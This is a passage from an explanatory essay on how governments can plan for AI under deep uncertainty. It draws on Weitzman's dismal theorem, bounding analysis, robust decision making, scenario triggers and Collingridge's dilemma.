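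The table gives a simplified version in which a is 2. Both columns give a 1 per cent chance that consumption halves. In the thin-tailed column, each further halving is ten times less likely than the one before. In the fat-tailed column, the chance of j halvings is 1 per cent divided by j⁴.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Probability × value, thin tail | Probability × value, fat tail |
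|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 1/128 | 16,384 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
| 1/1,024 | 1,048,576 | 0.00001 | 1.05 |

Adding up all the halvings to 1/128 gives 0.07 for the thin tail and 0.18 for the fat tail. Continuing to 1/1,024 barely changes the thin tail's total but raises the fat tail's to 1.8. More than half of that 1.8 comes from the last line, a one-in-a-million event.

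Weitzman removed the infinity by assuming a floor, a level of consumption below which society cannot survive. He derived the floor from how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. If it values its survival, per person, at 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the usual figure for one human life, the floor is about 1 per cent of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1 per cent. As in the table, the expected loss can depend heavily on the choice of floor, and Weitzman admitted that nobody has a good way to choose it. He argued that the only legitimate way to avoid this problem is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

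### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, accepted the mathematics but thought that the theorem's conditions seldom hold. One condition is that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he objected that a society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

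The tail must also be fat enough. If the chance that consumption falls to 1/x of its former level is proportional to x^(−k), the expected value of an extra unit is finite as long as k exceeds a. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1 per cent of cases. He estimated k at about 4.2 for all falls of at least 15 per cent, but only about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. Both estimates exceed Weitzman's value of 2 for a, though the second, which matters more here, has a wide margin of error. The data also cover individual countries, which can receive aid and trade from their neighbours in a collapse. That would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

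Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem contains no policies. He gave the example of a building code that bans houses within 100 metres of a fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. If planning for rarer earthquakes hardly changes the distance, those earthquakes matter little to the policy. If the distance keeps growing as rarer earthquakes are considered, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists. If the worst asteroids would destroy everything whatever people did, they should not affect the choice of policy. An infinite expected loss therefore does not show that a government should spend without limit.

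In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that the basic problem remained. He pointed out that carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years and had since reached 385. Economists could fit several formulas to the damage from slight warming, but these gave enormously different answers for extreme warming. Nordhaus thought evidence from ancient ice put a ceiling of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman's paper had already answered this kind of point, since a limit on temperature does not limit the harm that temperature would do.

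Later work left the question open. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three widely used climate-economy models. Two did not support the theorem, while the third supported it when the future counted for nearly as much as the present. Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when economists can rely on weighing costs against benefits.

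### Extreme gains as well as losses

Nordhaus ended his 2010 draft by suggesting that Weitzman's theorem might fit other dangers, such as asteroids and "robotic enslavement". AI shares the feature that worried Weitzman most, a scale parameter that nobody has observed at high values. Economists have measured how small amounts of AI affect output, but they do not know how much far more capable systems would amplify that effect. As with climate damage, economic models that agree about small changes diverge enormously for large ones.

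AI differs from climate change because its gains could also be extreme. Whether these gains would offset the losses depends on a, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If a is 2, becoming infinitely rich would benefit people only as much as halving their consumption would harm them. A 99 per cent chance of unlimited wealth, combined with a 1 per cent chance of falling to 1 per cent of present consumption, would be exactly as good as no change. If a is 1, any chance of unlimited wealth would outweigh that loss. These calculations count only consumption, and leave out longer lives and people who would never be born.

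Because AI could bring extreme gains, the losses from caution also have a fat tail. Slowing AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might delay a medicine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. The theorem cannot show which policy is safer. A credible limit on the damage from AI would help a great deal, but the argument for the limit could be flawed, so some probability of greater damage would remain.

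### Subtracting the known causes

Risk analysts have a method, called bounding analysis, that can cap the effect of something they hardly understand. They start from a measured total and subtract the least that each known cause must have contributed:

unknown cause ≤ total − minimum effects of the known causes

Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004), in *Bounding Poorly Characterized Risks*, applied this idea to lung cancer, which killed about 159,000 Americans in 2000. Estimates from studies of separate causes can add up to more deaths than occurred, and capping their sum at the actual total exposes the error. In a draft of the paper, *A Strategy for Bounding Attributable Risk*, they attributed 70 to 95 per cent of the deaths to smoking, 2 to 21 per cent to radon gas in homes and 1 to 5 per cent to asbestos.

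Subtracting the three minimums leaves at most 27 per cent for everything else, such as diesel fumes and arsenic. They also assumed that as many deaths as possible had more than one potential cause, which lowered the limit to 3.2 per cent. An estimate that diesel exhaust causes 1,787 cancers a year passed their check because it was well below the cap of roughly 5,000.

In *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology* (2004), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland objected that the inputs had no clear meaning. He asked why smoking's minimum share should be 70 per cent and not 67 or 75, and whether the analysts who chose it were certain or only fairly confident. He suspected that they had picked a round number. He also pointed out that when another study's estimate exceeds the cap, the cap may be wrong. The objection is strong against the 3.2 per cent figure, which depends on more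 assumptions than the simple subtraction.

Economists could use the method to put an upper limit on how much AI has already raised productivity. If productivity rose by 2 per cent and other causes certainly added at least 1.5 percentage points, AI added at most half a point. But some causes lower productivity, whereas no cause can contribute a negative number of deaths. If a trade war had also reduced productivity by one point, AI could have added up to 1.5 points. Analysts therefore need to account for causes that lowered productivity as well as those that raised it.

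Subtracting the effects of known causes from a total cannot set an upper limit on AI's effects in 2035, because nobody has measured the total for that year. Forecasting it would require a forecast of AI's effects, which the method was supposed to provide. Even where the total has a fixed maximum, such as 100 per cent of jobs, the future job losses from known causes are also only forecasts, so subtracting them adds no firm information.

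### Robust decision making

Planners who cannot agree on a limit can look for a policy that works tolerably well with or without one. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed such a method, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is meant for deep uncertainty. An analyst using it would:

1. list the available policies, the uncertain factors and the results that people care about;
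2. use computer models to work out how each policy would perform in a great many possible futures;
3. calculate the regret of each policy in each future, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for that future;
4. look for what the futures in which a promising policy fails have in common;
5. change the policy to reduce those failures, and repeat the process.

Suppose a government must choose between waiting and immediately expanding unemployment insurance and retraining. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

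| Policy | Slow disruption | Moderate disruption | Rapid disruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (5) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Prepare now | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 40 (0) | 10 |

Preparing has the lower maximum regret. It also has the lower expected cost if the chance of rapid disruption is above one in seven, even if moderate disruption is impossible. A minister who puts that chance at 20 per cent can therefore support the same policy as one who puts it at 60 per cent.

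The fourth and fifth steps might produce a better policy. Waiting fails because new programmes take years to set up, so the government could pass the laws and build the payment system now but leave most of the spending until later. If this costs 3, 16 and 45 billion in the three futures, its regrets are 3, 1 and 5 billion. The largest of these is half the largest regret from preparing fully.

The result still depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst added a future in which full preparation trained people for jobs that soon disappeared, and cost 80 billion more than waiting, the largest regret from full preparation would be 80 billion and waiting would look better. A policy can be robust only against futures that somebody has thought of. The method also doesn't remove Weitzman's difficulty, since an analyst can keep adding worse disasters until one of them determines the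 result. But it does let everyone see which future determines the ranking.

### Scenarios and triggers

When a full set of models would take too many resources, planners often write a few scenarios, each a consistent description of how events might unfold. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts this way, and suggest choosing plausible, high-impact scenarios that planners have not prepared for enough. They point out that military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

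Scenarios do not set bounds on the impact of machine intelligence, though readers may take the most extreme one as the worst case. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, for example, leaves out advances in robotics. Adding detail can also make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. If a scenario has five independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33 per cent.

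Governments can prepare for several scenarios and decide in advance which observable signs, or triggers, would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues give two examples:

- AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.
- AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Either sign would mean revising plans that assume AGI is far away. By autumn 2026, leading systems could do about half of METR's week-long software tasks, so the first sign may appear soon.

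Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what a system can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity. But they add that retraining capacity and benefits that workers can keep between jobs must be in place beforehand, because these take years to arrange.

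They also warn against automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single success changed policy very much. Officials may also disagree about what a result means. In February 2026, RAND's researchers put the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, at about 85 per cent, but elsewhere in the same study described leading systems as well below expert level on it. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

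A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 100-fold in the two years that a government might need to pass a law and set up an agency. A government with slow procedures therefore needs an earlier trigger, which will also produce more false alarms.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

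AI is already an example of the first half of the dilemma. Rules based on the Stanford panel's 2016 forecasts would have covered self-driving cars and medical scanners but might have missed general-purpose chatbots.

Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) that the dilemma relies on questionable assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. People often know something useful about a technology early on, especially when its developers have stated what they want it to do. Control can also be difficult at the start, when developers are competing for investment, and possible much later. Governments phased out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals after decades of use. These successes weaken the claim that late control is impossible, but people suffered harm in the meantime.

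Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma, and he recommended making decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply. For example, a city that wants to use AI in its benefits office could sign short contracts, keep some staff who can do the work without AI, and start with one district.

### Waiting or acting early

The best argument for waiting is that early rules have drawbacks that are hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than new ones, barriers to sharing AI models openly, and restrictions that stop people from using AI to defend against attacks. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Money spent on unlikely dangers also cannot be spent on present problems, and, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example, a planner who appeals to a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify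 almost any amount of spending.

The case for acting early is that some harms would be severe and hard to reverse, and much of the preparation would be useful anyway. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, a government that waited would not have time to hire experts or develop ways to test AI systems. If it arrives in 2050, those experts and tests would still help with earlier systems.

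These arguments mostly concern different measures. Training officials, testing AI systems and collecting better data cost little compared with the losses they might prevent, and a government can stop doing them. A ban on a whole class of systems could cost much more and needs stronger evidence, unless the harm would be irreversible. In that case, waiting for proof could be the worse mistake. But even cheap preparations take time. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready by then. They therefore advise starting immediately with whatever a government can finish soonest.
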